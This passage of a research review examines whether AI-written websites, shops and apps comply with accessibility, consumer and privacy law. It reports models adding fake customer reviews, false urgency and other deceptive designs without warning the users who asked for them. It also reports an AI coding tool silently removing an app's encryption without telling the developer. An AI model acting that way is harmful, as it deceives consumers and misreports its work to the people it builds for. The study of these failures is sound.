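Huq and colleagues also asked three blind people to complete tasks on six of the sites, two for each of three projects, one built with the general Skill and one without. The sites built without the Skill came from the top quarter by score, but the testers still reported 38 problems on them, counting each tester's list separately, and 32 on the sites built with it. In the nine comparisons of a tester's two lists for a project, the site built with the Skill did better in five, the same in three and worse in one. This is weak confirmation of the Skill's benefit, because the test had only three people and three pairs of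 sites. It also couldn't confirm low contrast, the most widespread fault, because contrast makes no difference to someone who is blind.

The number of elements the checkers flagged was a poor guide to how hard a site was to use. The checkers flagged 25 elements on the travel journal built without a Skill, but the testers reported only two or three problems each. On the meal planner, the checkers flagged 15 elements, and the testers reported five, seven and ten problems.

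### Comparison with websites built by people

Human-built websites are also mostly inaccessible. Each year WebAIM runs one automated checker on the home pages of a million popular websites. In 2026, 95.9% had detectable WCAG failures, according to WebAbility's *ADA Compliance for Websites*. This figure is not comparable with the 100% failure rate of the 90 agent-built sites, because Huq and colleagues used three checkers and went deep into each site. Some of the popular pages must also contain AI-written code by 2026, so WebAIM's figure is not a purely human baseline.

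*Human or LLM?* (Suh and Malek, 2025) made a more direct comparison with older models. Suh and Malek took ten open-source websites, including those of the programming tools Django, Flutter and Bootstrap, and had a model summarise each page's code block by block. A separate copy of the model then rewrote each block from the summary alone. The researchers put the new code into the site and measured what share of the elements that could have a violation did have one.

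The human-written code had a violation rate of 42.5% with IBM's checker, against 34.7% for GPT-4o and 34.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The rates with QualWeb were 12.5%, 10.5% and 11.3%, respectively. GPT-4o did much better than people on contrast and on text alternatives for images. It did worse than people on ARIA, a set of code attributes that tell assistive software what an element is and does. Developers need ARIA for complicated controls.

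The models' advantage is less general than these averages suggest. According to IBM's checker, GPT-4o's code was more accessible than the human code on six sites and less accessible on four, and two sites account for about four-fifths of the difference. The models also had an easier task than a coding agent does, because they rewrote parts of a site that people had already designed. The study shows that models could match or beat typical human code, which was poor, at this task.

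Asking for accessibility made the code less accessible in most of these tests. When the prompt told GPT-4o to follow accessibility guidelines, its violation rate on IBM's checker rose from 34.7% to 38.6%. When the prompt also included correct and incorrect examples for every type of violation, the rate reached 44.9%, higher than the rate for human-written code. The researchers found that such prompts led models to add accessibility attributes where they conflicted with the rest of the code. Huq and colleagues saw the same kind of mistake in much newer models, but the instructions still helped those models overall.

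Suh and Malek then built a method called FeedA11y ("a11y" is short for "accessibility"). A model first writes the page with no mention of accessibility. A second model inspects the result, using a checker's guidelines, WCAG test rules and the actual colours and sizes of the elements, and lists specific violations. The first report goes into another round of editing, in which a model may change only the faulty snippets and then reviews its own changes. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if nothing changes. The researchers used one checker's guidelines for the feedback and the other checker for the final grade, so that the method wasn't graded by the same checker that had guided it.

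FeedA11y cut the rate on IBM's checker to 29.2% for GPT-4o and 30.0% for Qwen. On QualWeb, Qwen's rate fell slightly, from 11.3% to 10.7%, while GPT-4o's rose from 10.5% to 11.2%. Most of GPT-4o's improvement on IBM's checker came from one site, Django's. Specific feedback seems to work better than a general request, but these results are weak evidence for that.

Other research has similar gaps. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published up to November 2025. Missing or vague text alternatives came up in 21 of them and low contrast in 16, but very few considered whether people with cognitive disabilities could follow a page. The review lists only nine studies that involved participants with disabilities and twelve that reported no participants. More than half of the 33 studies used GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about the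 models people now use to build websites.

### What automated checkers cannot see

A checker can measure the contrast between two colours or find a picture without a text alternative, but it can't compare a description with what the picture shows. If the grocer's page lists this week's vegetables only in a photo, the checker will pass a description that reads "box", or one that names vegetables that aren't in the box. Invented details are a risk particular to AI-written pages, and four of the studies in Aljedaani and Mollik's review reported them in image descriptions.

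Checkers are also weak at testing anything that unfolds over time. A customer who mistypes a card number needs an error message that explains what to correct, and a screen-reader user has to hear it at the right moment. Someone using only a keyboard needs to move through the form in an order that makes sense. Testing along a user's path, as Huq and colleagues did, lets the checker examine more of the site, but a person still has to judge whether the steps are understandable.

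The tools' output reflects part of this limit. IBM's checker separates confirmed violations from possible ones and from questions that need human judgement. Suh and Malek counted only the confirmed violations, which is reasonable for a comparison, but a page with no confirmed violations may still have many unresolved items.

Different checkers can also give very different results for the same page. Suh and Malek report an extreme case for Django's human-written site, where 89.4% of the relevant elements failed on IBM's checker and 2.1% failed on QualWeb. The tools apply different rules and count different elements, so a clean report from one is weak evidence that another would find no problems.

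Even a page that met every WCAG criterion might not satisfy the law. Under Title II, a public body must still communicate effectively with a person who needs another format, even when the content falls under one of the rule's exceptions. The European Act also requires covered businesses to explain publicly how their service meets the accessibility requirements. Title III has no official technical standard.

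A failed check doesn't prove a breach either. The publisher may be exempt, and American public bodies may use a different design if they can show it is at least as accessible. They can also argue that a change would be an undue burden. For the grocer, the checker's report is most useful as a list of likely barriers to fix.

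## Do the shops and marketing that models produce mislead consumers?

Automated checkers can't judge whether a shop misleads its customers, so researchers who study AI-built shops have people look for *deceptive designs* (also called dark patterns), which are interfaces that steer people into choices against their interests. Many of these designs are legal, so measuring how often models build unlawful shops requires comparing the designs with the consumer law that applies to each shop.

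### What the law requires of a shop page

Consumer law has precise rules about what a shop page must show, and general standards that forbid traders from misleading customers by any means. The EU and the UK have more of the precise rules than US federal law does.

| | EU | UK | US (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Full price, including taxes and compulsory fees, before the order | The same | Full price up front in some sectors, such as event tickets and hotels |
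| Order button | Must say "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear | The same | No set wording |
| Changing one's mind | 14 days for most online purchases, with an online withdrawal function since June 2026 | 14 days for most online purchases | No general right for online purchases |
| Ending a subscription | Differs by member state | A 2024 Act requires an easy way out, but not before autumn 2026 | A "simple" way to stop the charges |
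| Fake reviews | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

The order button is the clearest example of a precise rule. If the button in an EU shop says only "Confirm", the order does not bind the customer, even if the price appears directly above the button. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that only the words on the button count.

Many online shops in the EU have had to provide a withdrawal function since 19 June 2026, when the national laws under Directive 2023/2673 began to apply. The function must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and customers who have a right of withdrawal must be able to use it throughout the 14-day withdrawal period. Fresh vegetables are exempt from the right of withdrawal because they spoil, so a grocer who sells them needs the function only if they also sell goods such as aprons and cookbooks. A model that imitates existing shops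 will probably leave the function out, because shops built before 2026 did not need it.

The EU has no single rule on how customers end a subscription. Germany requires a visible cancellation button that works without an account, while Dutch customers must be able to cancel through the channel they used to subscribe, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. France also requires a cancellation button, according to ECC-Net, a network of European consumer advice centres.

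In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 that would have required businesses to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before businesses had to comply, because the agency had skipped a required analysis of costs and benefits. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 still requires online sellers that renew subscriptions automatically to disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's express consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. Some states go further. California, for example, requires businesses to let people who subscribed online cancel online.

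All three jurisdictions also ban misleading practices in general. EU and UK law add lists of practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end.

### A test of 1,080 shop components

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) build 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart, a banner with current deals and a form for cancelling a membership. Each model built each part six times under each of three sets of instructions. One set stressed business goals, another stressed the user's interests, and the third mentioned neither. This produced 1,080 parts in total.

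The models also had to explain why they had chosen the colours and layout, what would make the component appear, and what a user could do with it. Annotators with a background in interaction design then used an existing classification to look for deceptive designs. A design counted only if at least two annotators agreed on it.

The paper reports at least one deceptive design in 603 components (55.8%) and two or more in 330 (30.6%). The 55.8% figure includes components built to serve business goals, so it is slightly too high as an estimate of the default rate. The rate was 52.5% when the instructions mentioned neither interest.

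DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. All four models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so these rates don't describe what a shopkeeper would get today.

The rate of deceptive designs depended much more on the type of component than on the model. All 72 deal banners had a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of the membership sign-up forms and 81.9% of the cancellation forms. The rate was 6.9% for order tracking and 5.6% for search panels. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which parts of a shop the researchers chose to test.

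The annotators recorded 1,061 deceptive designs. Of these, 671 were "interface interference", which means using the look of a page to push people towards a choice. In 226 cases the design did this with colour, such as a red button meant to create urgency. Another 114 designs left out important information, mostly by asking for personal details without explaining how the shop would use them. Less common designs included sign-up windows that nobody could close, warnings about what members would lose by leaving, and carts that did not let customers remove an item.

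Many of these labels rest more on the model's explanation than on the component itself, because the annotators had found that they often couldn't judge a design by its appearance. The same colour might be harmless or manipulative. Two identical red buttons could therefore receive different labels if only one model wrote that red creates urgency. Asking a model to justify its colours may also encourage it to come up with such a reason. However, the test was lenient in that the components contained no JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, so the annotators could not have caught a countdown that restarts on every visit.

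Chen and colleagues compared their results with *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of about 11,000 shopping websites. Social engineering, which includes messages about low stock and other customers' purchases, made up 91.0% of the deceptive designs on those sites but only 14.0% of those in the AI-written components. Interface interference made up 5.6% on the sites and 63.2% in the components. Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely more on visual steering than human designers do. The studies' different methods could explain much of the gap, because the older study searched the text of pages and could hardly have detected a manipulative colour.

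### Which of the designs are illegal?

A red "Buy" button counts as deceptive in this test if the model chose red to create urgency. No EU, UK or US rule forbids red buttons, and a court would probably not find that the colour alone misled anyone. A grey button labelled "Confirm" puts no pressure on anyone but breaks the EU's order-button rule.

The cancellation forms are harder to judge. Some only listed the benefits a member would lose, which is generally lawful if the list is true. The most extreme form offered a "Pause Membership" option and no way to cancel. If the rest of the website has no way to cancel either, it breaks German law, and the customer can then end the contract at any time without notice. It probably breaks US federal law too, because a pause does not end the charges for good. But the same form may be lawful if the account page has a working cancellation button, and an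 annotator who sees only the form can't tell whether it does.

The deal banners had the highest rate of deceptive designs, but whether a banner is lawful depends mainly on facts about the shop. "30% off until Sunday" is lawful if the discount is real and ends on Sunday. In the EU, the shop must usually also state the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. Chen and colleagues told the models to write each component's text without general placeholders, so the models had to invent the deals. Because there was no shop, these claims were neither true nor false, but they would become false if a grocer published them without offering the deal.

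*Dark Patterns at Scale* found at least one dark pattern on about 11% of the human-built shops it studied, but outright deceptive practices on only 183, about one in seven of the sites with dark patterns. Chen and colleagues have published their components and labels, so lawyers could do a similar count for AI-written designs.

That count could also include breaches that the annotators had no reason to record. A missing postal address or an unclear order button can break EU law without manipulating anyone. The share of components that would be illegal could therefore be higher or lower than 55.8%.

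The EU may soon ban more of these designs. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would forbid interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A similarly worded EU ban already exists but covers only online platforms such as marketplaces, while Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface.

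An annex would list designs that are illegal in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) counts ten. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. It also reports that every online subscription would need a termination button, and that a free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted. Traders outside the EU would have to comply if they target EU consumers.

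Under these rules, a shop that let members pause but not cancel would be illegal throughout the EU. It would remain unclear whether the red button was legal, because a regulator would have to show that it was likely to manipulate consumers or distort their decisions.

The Commission could add designs to the list without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and want it to cover offline practices too. The power would also make a model's legal knowledge go out of date faster, because a design could become illegal after the model is trained. None of this is law yet, as the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions. The rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

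Researchers could get closer to a legal measure by weighting designs according to the harm they do. *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting* (Lin, 2026), a workshop paper without results, proposes doing this for 600 designs from vibe-coding tools such as Cursor, v0 and Framer AI. A nagging pop-up would score 1, forced registration 3, and a free trial that turns into a paid plan without warning 5.

Lin's automated first step would also flag low-contrast text as a possible deceptive design. This could produce many false alarms, because low contrast is common on agent-built websites of every kind.

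### How instructions change the designs

The business instructions in Chen and colleagues' test listed nine goals, such as maximising sales, keeping people on the site for longer and reducing the number of abandoned carts. These instructions raised the share of components with a deceptive design from 52.5% to 68.3%. The number of deceptive designs rose from 294 to 504, but 175 of the 210 additional ones were interface interference, the category that includes coloured buttons. The instructions may therefore have had a much smaller effect on how many components break the law.

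Shopkeepers who use these tools presumably want to sell more, and many will say so. The higher rate is probably the better guide for them, although few would list nine separate targets.

The instructions that stressed users' interests lowered the rate by 5.8 points, to 46.7%, not a statistically significant difference. They listed seven principles of usable design, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks, and none mentioned honesty. One called for "high visibility", which some models cited as a reason for brightly coloured sales banners.

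Chen and colleagues then tried three new sets of instructions that addressed deception more directly. The first was a single sentence telling the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs. The second gave six rules that defined such designs, and the third listed twelve human values, such as autonomy, privacy and informed consent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 each built six types of component six times under each set, for a total of 216 components. The researchers compared these with the matching components from the first test.

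| Instructions | Components with a deceptive design (of 72) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 36) | DeepSeek-V3 (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first test) | 39 (54.2%) | 22 | 17 |
| Usable design (first test) | 41 (56.9%) | 19 | 22 |
| Avoid deceptive designs | 35 (48.6%) | 17 | 18 |
| Definition of deceptive designs | 33 (45.8%) | 16 | 17 |
| Human values | 28 (38.9%) | 11 | 17 |

The differences between the five rows were not statistically significant, although Chen and colleagues call the human-values instructions the most effective. If the instructions had no effect, chance would still produce differences this large about one time in five. The whole improvement came from Gemini, whose count fell by half, while DeepSeek's did not change. Gemini's drop is large enough to be worth testing again with current models.

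It is also unclear whether the values themselves made the difference, because some of the benefit may have come from one specific instruction. One of the twelve values was an instruction to disclose what information the shop collects, and missing disclosures of this kind were among the most common faults in the first test.

### Fake reviews and advertising copy

An earlier study found content much more clearly illegal than a red button. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build pages for a made-up shoe company using the free version of ChatGPT, which mainly ran GPT-4o. Some built a product overview and others built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. The participants then asked ChatGPT twice to change the page so that more customers would choose the company's own shoe or sign up for the newsletter. They used their own words and did not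 ask for anything manipulative.

All 20 websites contained at least one deceptive design. The average was five and the maximum was nine. The designs included limited-time offers, countdown timers and fake customer reviews. ChatGPT gave only one disclaimer in the study and never warned a participant about the designs. Only four participants raised concerns, even when the researchers asked them about the social implications of their pages. In a smaller trial, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same problem.

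Krauß and colleagues describe the prompts as neutral, but "we need to get more people to buy our product" is a business goal. Their result is therefore more comparable to the 68.3% that Chen and colleagues found with business instructions than to the 52.5% without them. A whole page also has room for more deceptive designs than a single component. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, so Krauß and colleagues' study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens now.

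Chen and colleagues did not find invented endorsements of this kind, probably because they tested isolated components. Such tests may miss some of the most clearly illegal content. A grocer who opened a new shop with five-star reviews from customers who don't exist would break the law in the EU, the UK and the United States. A professional developer might recognise the reviews as sample text and replace them, but a grocer might assume they are part of the finished design. The model could prevent this by labelling the reviews as examples.

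Genuine reviews can also mislead. In 24 of Chen and colleagues' components, mostly product lists, the model showed high ratings without saying how many reviews they were based on. EU law requires shops that show reviews to explain whether and how they check that the reviews come from real customers, but it does not expressly require them to give the number of reviews.

Companies sold tools for faking popularity long before people used language models to build shops. *Dark Patterns at Scale* found companies that sold add-ons for generating fake orders, and one advertised its product on a page titled "Fake it till you make it".

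In 2024 the FTC accused the company behind Rytr, an AI writing tool, of providing a service that turned brief prompts into detailed reviews containing specifics the user had never supplied. The company settled, but the FTC set aside the settlement order in December 2025, so the case offers little guidance on when a tool's maker is liable along with the trader who publishes the review.

Neither Krauß and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues had models write advertisements for a real product and then checked the claims, so their results can't show how often AI-written advertising is false. Such a test would have to give the model facts about the seller, because whether a claim like "grown within 20 miles" is true depends on the grocer.

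Health claims about food would be easier to test in the EU than in the US, because EU advertisers may use only authorised claims. A grocer may write that vitamin C contributes to the normal function of the immune system if the food contains enough of it, but may not promise that oranges prevent colds. Researchers could compare AI-written advertisements with the official list of authorised claims. Under US federal law, the legality of the promise about oranges would generally depend on the scientific evidence for it, so an expert would have to assess each claim.

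## Does the software that models write protect personal data as the law requires?

Most of what privacy law governs is invisible to customers, such as which outside companies an online shop's pages contact, what its database keeps, and what is left after a customer asks the shop to delete an account. There is little direct evidence on how well AI-built software handles these things. The closest measurement comes from Android apps, and much of the other evidence concerns human developers.

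### Privacy law as programming tasks

Under the GDPR, a business may use personal data only if it has one of six lawful bases, such as consent or the need to carry out a contract. A grocer needs a customer's address to deliver a vegetable box, so the contract covers the address and the order page needs no consent box for it. Passing the customer's browsing history to an advertising company serves a different purpose and needs its own basis.

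Other duties also affect the code. Data minimisation means collecting and using no more than the purpose requires, so the form should leave out the date of birth, and a page that displays first names should not fetch each customer's whole record. To respect a storage limit, the shop needs a scheduled job that deletes old records. To answer an access request, it needs a way to export everything it holds on one person. Deletion has to cover every table, log and outside service that holds a copy. A sign-up page works without any of this code, so an agent's tests can pass even if the agent didn't write it.

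### What may load before the visitor clicks

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a website stores or reads information on a visitor's device, unless the service strictly needs that information. A website may immediately set a cookie that remembers the shopping cart, but it needs consent to load an advertising tracker. The command that loads the tracker therefore belongs inside the function that runs when the visitor presses "Accept". If the command sits at the top of the page instead, the tracker runs before the visitor has read the consent banner.

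In California, by contrast, a business may sell adults' personal data, or share it for targeted advertising, until the person opts out (Kesari, Breaux and colleagues, 2025, *From Legal Text to Tech Specs*). A browser can opt out automatically through Global Privacy Control, a setting that sends a signal with each page request. Californian law requires businesses to treat this signal as an opt-out, so the code must check for it before loading an advertising tracker.

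| What happens | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The page opens | Only what the service needs may load | Trackers may load, unless the browser sends an opt-out signal |
| The visitor refuses | Trackers stay off | The business stops selling data or sharing it for targeted advertising, but may keep its own statistics |
| The visitor wants to opt back in | One clear choice is enough | Two steps: a request and a separate confirmation |
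| The visitor is a child | A parent must consent below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16 | No sale or sharing under 16 without an opt-in, which a parent must give for a child under 13 |
| The customer asks for deletion | The business deletes the data, with limited exceptions | The business deletes what it collected from the customer, with wider exceptions |

California's law covers only businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, so a small grocer is probably exempt. The GDPR has no general exemption for small businesses. A large shop that sells in both places can't rely on a European cookie banner alone, because that doesn't meet California's requirements for letting customers opt out.

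A cookie banner can also break EU law. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) checks for banners that omit the purposes of data collection from the first screen or make visitors pay to refuse. It treats charging for refusal as a breach of the GDPR's rule that consent must be freely given, although lawyers dispute whether charging is always unlawful.

### Security flaws are a different problem

Reports on the dangers of vibe coding mostly concern security. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed vibe-coded applications it examined, and rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high severity. Many would let an outsider read or change data without permission.

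That figure is not a rate of privacy breaches, because a secure app can still send data on every visitor's behaviour to an advertiser without consent, and a vulnerable app may hold no personal data. But the GDPR requires appropriate security, so a serious security flaw in a shop's customer database can also break privacy law.

Privacy International's *Bad Vibes* describes a health app that had both a security flaw and a problem with who could see users' data. An experienced developer had an AI tool build the app, in which users log their medication, blood pressure and anxiety scores. The tool's code stored passwords without a standard protection against cracking. It also let administrators see aggregated user data by default, without any attack. Whether this access was unlawful depends on whether the administrators needed the data and could recognise individuals in it. Privacy International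 examined only four projects, so its report doesn't show how common these problems are.

### Data minimisation in Android apps

Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, studied data minimisation because programmers control it directly. They read the code of 1,114 open-source Android apps and sorted their findings into ten recurring situations, such as requesting a permission, searching the contact list, writing to a log and backing up data. They then used a program to look for evidence of how 9,875 apps, each with at least 10 million downloads, handled these situations.

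The program found such evidence in 76.4% of the apps, but this is not the share of apps with a problem. Some of the ten indicators also count good practice, such as deleting old data or leaving fingerprint checks to the phone's operating system. The results for single indicators are more informative:

- 46.4% of apps allowed backups without limiting what they included.
- 19.8% declared permissions that their code did not appear to use.
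- 8.6% sent data from a sensitive source to an outside server, though the program could not tell whether the app needed to.

Liao and Xing checked up to 30 flagged apps per indicator by hand. The backup findings they checked were all correct, but nearly a quarter of those for unused permissions were false alarms. They did not estimate how many problems the program missed.

This is good evidence about practices in popular, mostly human-written apps, but it does not show that the apps break the law. For example, Android's automatic backup goes to the user's own Google account, and whether an unlimited backup violates the GDPR depends on what the app stores and why.

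The study's test of models was much smaller. Liao and Xing wrote 30 prompts, three for each situation, that described an app's functions without mentioning privacy. One prompt was for an app that shows the weather at the user's location. Three models and the coding tool Cursor each built all 30 apps, and the researchers counted risky practices with the same program and a manual check.

| Tool | Risky practices in 30 apps | Backups without limits | All others |
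|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 20 | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57 | 28 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59 | 28 | 31 |
| Cursor | 57 | 28 | 29 |

About half of the risky practices are the same omission, which concerns backups and appears in nearly every app. The rest average about one per app and include requesting permissions at launch, leaving account data unencrypted and setting no expiry date for data. Some of these would worry a privacy lawyer more than the backup omission. None of the tools mishandled biometric data such as fingerprints.

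Liao and Xing conclude that models learn risky practices from human code and amplify them. The results fit the first claim, since human-written and model-written apps both handled biometrics soundly and had unlimited backups as their most common problem. But the study did not trace any output to training data, and a model that writes only what the prompt calls for would leave out an optional backup file even if it had not learned to do so from human code. The evidence for amplification is weaker still, because the study compared apps built from one prompt with apps that have 10 million users and have usually had years of professional work.

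When the researchers added their own coding guidelines to the prompts, the count fell to zero for all four tools. The guidelines covered the same ten situations that the researchers then checked, so the models had instructions for everything they were tested on. With those instructions, they could evidently write the safer code. It is unknown whether a general instruction such as "respect users' privacy" would have had the same effect. The study also does not report whether the revised apps still worked, which matters because an accessibility Skill broke some of the websites in Huq and colleagues' test.

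### Turning a consent rule into a software change

An agent that plans before it writes code has to turn a legal rule into a description of what the software should do. Kesari and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on this step, using a California rule on opting in to the sale or sharing of personal data.

The researchers began with real app-store descriptions. The model turned each one into *use cases*, which are short accounts of what must be true before a user does something, the steps that follow and the result. One described a listener who browses an audiobook app and saves a title. The researchers picked 30 use cases and gave the model the text of the rule. The model decided whether each use case needed a change to comply and, if so, wrote a small program to edit the description. Legal and technical reviewers judged the results.

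The model judged 53.3% of the 30 use cases correctly when asked a plain yes-or-no question, and 66.7% when it reasoned step by step first. The published figures imply that 14 use cases broke the rule and needed a change, so answering "no" every time would also have scored 53.3%. With reasoning, the model flagged 12 use cases, eight of them correctly, and missed the other six that broke the rule.

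The edits were worse. Eight of the 12 edited use cases complied with the rule, but only two of those eight were also consistent with the rest of the description. In one failure, the model added steps to ask for the user's consent even though the use case began by saying the user had already opted in. That error is less serious than the six missed cases, since asking twice only annoys a customer, while each missed case would have left a breach in place.

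These results are weak evidence about current coding agents because the model is more than two years old, the sample is tiny, and the model edited descriptions, not working code. The model's edits satisfied the legal text it was given but contradicted the rest of the software, much as models in the accessibility studies added attributes that conflicted with the rest of a page. This kind of failure is still worth looking for in newer systems.

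### How well human developers do

Professional developers also do badly. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, gave 30 of them up to five hours to work on a health app in a laboratory in Germany. Three of the tasks raised a privacy issue that a working solution could ignore:

- Deleting a patient's account also meant removing the patient from the backups.
- A tool for searching past treatments had to keep doctors from seeing other doctors' patients.
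- An advertising email needed the recipients' consent.

The researchers did not mention privacy to one group of ten developers, who fully solved 1 of their 30 tasks. They told a second group of ten to comply with privacy law, and that group fully solved 3 of 29. A third group of ten received the same instruction and could also message a privacy expert, though only four did. That group fully solved 7 of 30. In all, 79 of the 90 attempts did not fully solve the task.

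Some of those attempts were unfinished, so the total overstates how often finished code broke the law. But 13 developers got the advertising email working, and none of them checked for consent. The two who built a consent check did not finish the email function.

Knowing the rule was not enough for these developers either. In interviews afterwards, ten said that deletion should cover backups, but only two of them had done this. The interview may have prompted them to think of backups. The researchers also applied a strict standard. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, accepts that deleted data may remain in backups for a limited time until new backups overwrite it.

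Asking a chatbot for advice helps developers find more privacy issues, but not always the important ones. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws*, had 30 developers look for privacy problems in the description of a fitness app. The developers spent ten minutes using their own knowledge, then ten minutes each with web search and ChatGPT, in varying order. They added an average of 9.9 new issues and remedies with ChatGPT, compared with 1.8 with web search. A few people raised the ChatGPT average by pasting in its whole answer, and the median was only 4.5. The answers were often generic and missed problems specific to the app. By the end, only nine developers had noted that the app transferred data outside the EU, and only two had noted that it shared users' locations.

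Live websites have similar problems. In March 2026 the privacy firm webXray tested whether popular websites respect the Global Privacy Control opt-out signal. According to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026), webXray visited 7,587 sites popular in California with the signal on and off. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies despite the opt-out.

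The audit attributes much of this to a few large advertising companies. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) gives failure rates of 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. Google replied that the audit rests on a misunderstanding of its products, and Microsoft said that some of its cookies are necessary for other purposes. They are partly right, because a cookie alone does not prove that anyone sold or shared the visitor's data, so the 55% is a rate of suspected breaches. Like WebAIM's accessibility figure, it is not a purely human baseline.

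The audit matters for AI-built pages because the faulty code often comes from a third party. According to webXray, Meta's tracking code never checks for the signal. If a coding agent adds that code exactly as Meta supplies it, the shop's page will ignore the signal too, and the shop may be fined. California fined Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney $2.75 million in February 2026 for ignoring the signal, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*. An agent could avoid this by making the page check for the signal before it loads the tracker.

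### Privacy notices that models write

The GDPR also requires a business to tell people who is collecting their data, why, on what legal basis and for how long. A model can produce a fluent privacy notice in seconds, but researchers have rarely studied how these notices are generated. Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 290 papers on privacy policies and similar documents, and only 32 dealt with generating them.

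Termageddon, a company that sells privacy policies, published one of the few checks of an AI-written privacy notice. Its article, *Can ChatGPT artificial intelligence write your privacy policy*, examined one notice that ChatGPT wrote for a business under the GDPR. The notice listed what data the business used and why, but left out the company's name, its contact details and the legal basis for using the data. ChatGPT could not have known the name unless the user supplied it, though it could have asked. Because a competitor did the check and it covered a single notice, it shows only that such omissions happen.

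Even a complete notice may be false. If it promises that the shop deletes inactive accounts after a year, the software has to delete them. In another of Privacy International's projects, the AI tool removed the encryption from a messaging app without telling the developer, which would have made a notice promising encrypted messages false. Human organisations also have mismatches between their policies and their software. Saha, Stäcker and colleagues interviewed 15 developers for *From Lines of Code to Lines of Policy?* and identified "symbolic compliance", in which a company keeps up the appearance of following its policy while the software does something else, as an important cause.

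*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* examined custom versions of ChatGPT that outside creators had connected to other services. About 35% of the data fields in those connections let the app pass on sensitive or identifying information, but only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies fully disclosed this. The study checked whether the policies were accurate but didn't examine whether a model had written them.

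A coding agent's advantage over a lawyer with a template is that it can read the code that handles the data. Pan and colleagues list using code as evidence for a privacy notice's statements among the open opportunities for research. The grocer would still need to give the agent facts that are not in the code, such as how long the accountant keeps invoices.

### The missing test

To test directly whether models comply by default, a tester would start with requests that do not mention privacy. Some requests, such as "show me how many people visit" or "advertise to people who left without buying", should call for outside services, because tracking rules apply only to pages with trackers. The tester would open each finished page in a fresh browser and record which servers it contacts before any click, after a refusal, after acceptance, and with Global Privacy Control switched on. WebXray's audit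 used part of this method on existing websites.

Recording a website's network traffic would reveal faults that don't show on the screen. The University of Bamberg's *Privacy Range* lists several, including forms that send what a visitor types to another company before the visitor submits it, and fonts that load from an outside server, which discloses the visitor's internet address. In 2022 a Munich court awarded a visitor €100 because a website had loaded a font from Google in this way. A model that copies common web design could easily write code that does the same. Having another model review the code would be a poor substitute for recording the traffic, judging by the low scores in Ran and colleagues' Android benchmark.

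The tester would then create a customer, request a copy of the customer's data, ask for deletion, and search the database, logs and backups for whatever remained. Lawyers would have to assess the points that need judgement, such as whether the shop needed a telephone number and whether the notice matched the code. Asking the same models about each rule separately would let the tester measure the application gap. Agents could also attempt the three health-app tasks that most of the professional developers failed, to compare them directly with people. For the Californian part, the request to the model would have to describe a business large enough for the law to apply.

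## What do benchmarks of legal compliance measure and find?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, all scored the same way so that researchers can compare models. Since late 2025, several teams have published benchmarks that test whether AI agents comply with the law while doing some other job. Most of these benchmarks score actions, such as fetching a web page or sending out customer data. Of the five below, only Copyright-Bench comes close to scoring an artifact, and it covers only a single picture.

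### Choosing a picture for a website

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave agents a folder of 200 photographs and had them choose one for the top of a hiking website, for T-shirts and caps, or for the cover of a presentation to investors. Half came from the US National Park Service and are in the public domain, so anyone may use them. The other half came from DepositPhotos, which sells licences for its pictures.

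The researchers matched each free photograph with a restricted one of similar content and quality, and left out pictures with watermarks. An agent could reliably tell the two kinds apart only by opening each file's separate record and reading the copyright notice. It could always finish the job lawfully because 100 of the pictures were free.

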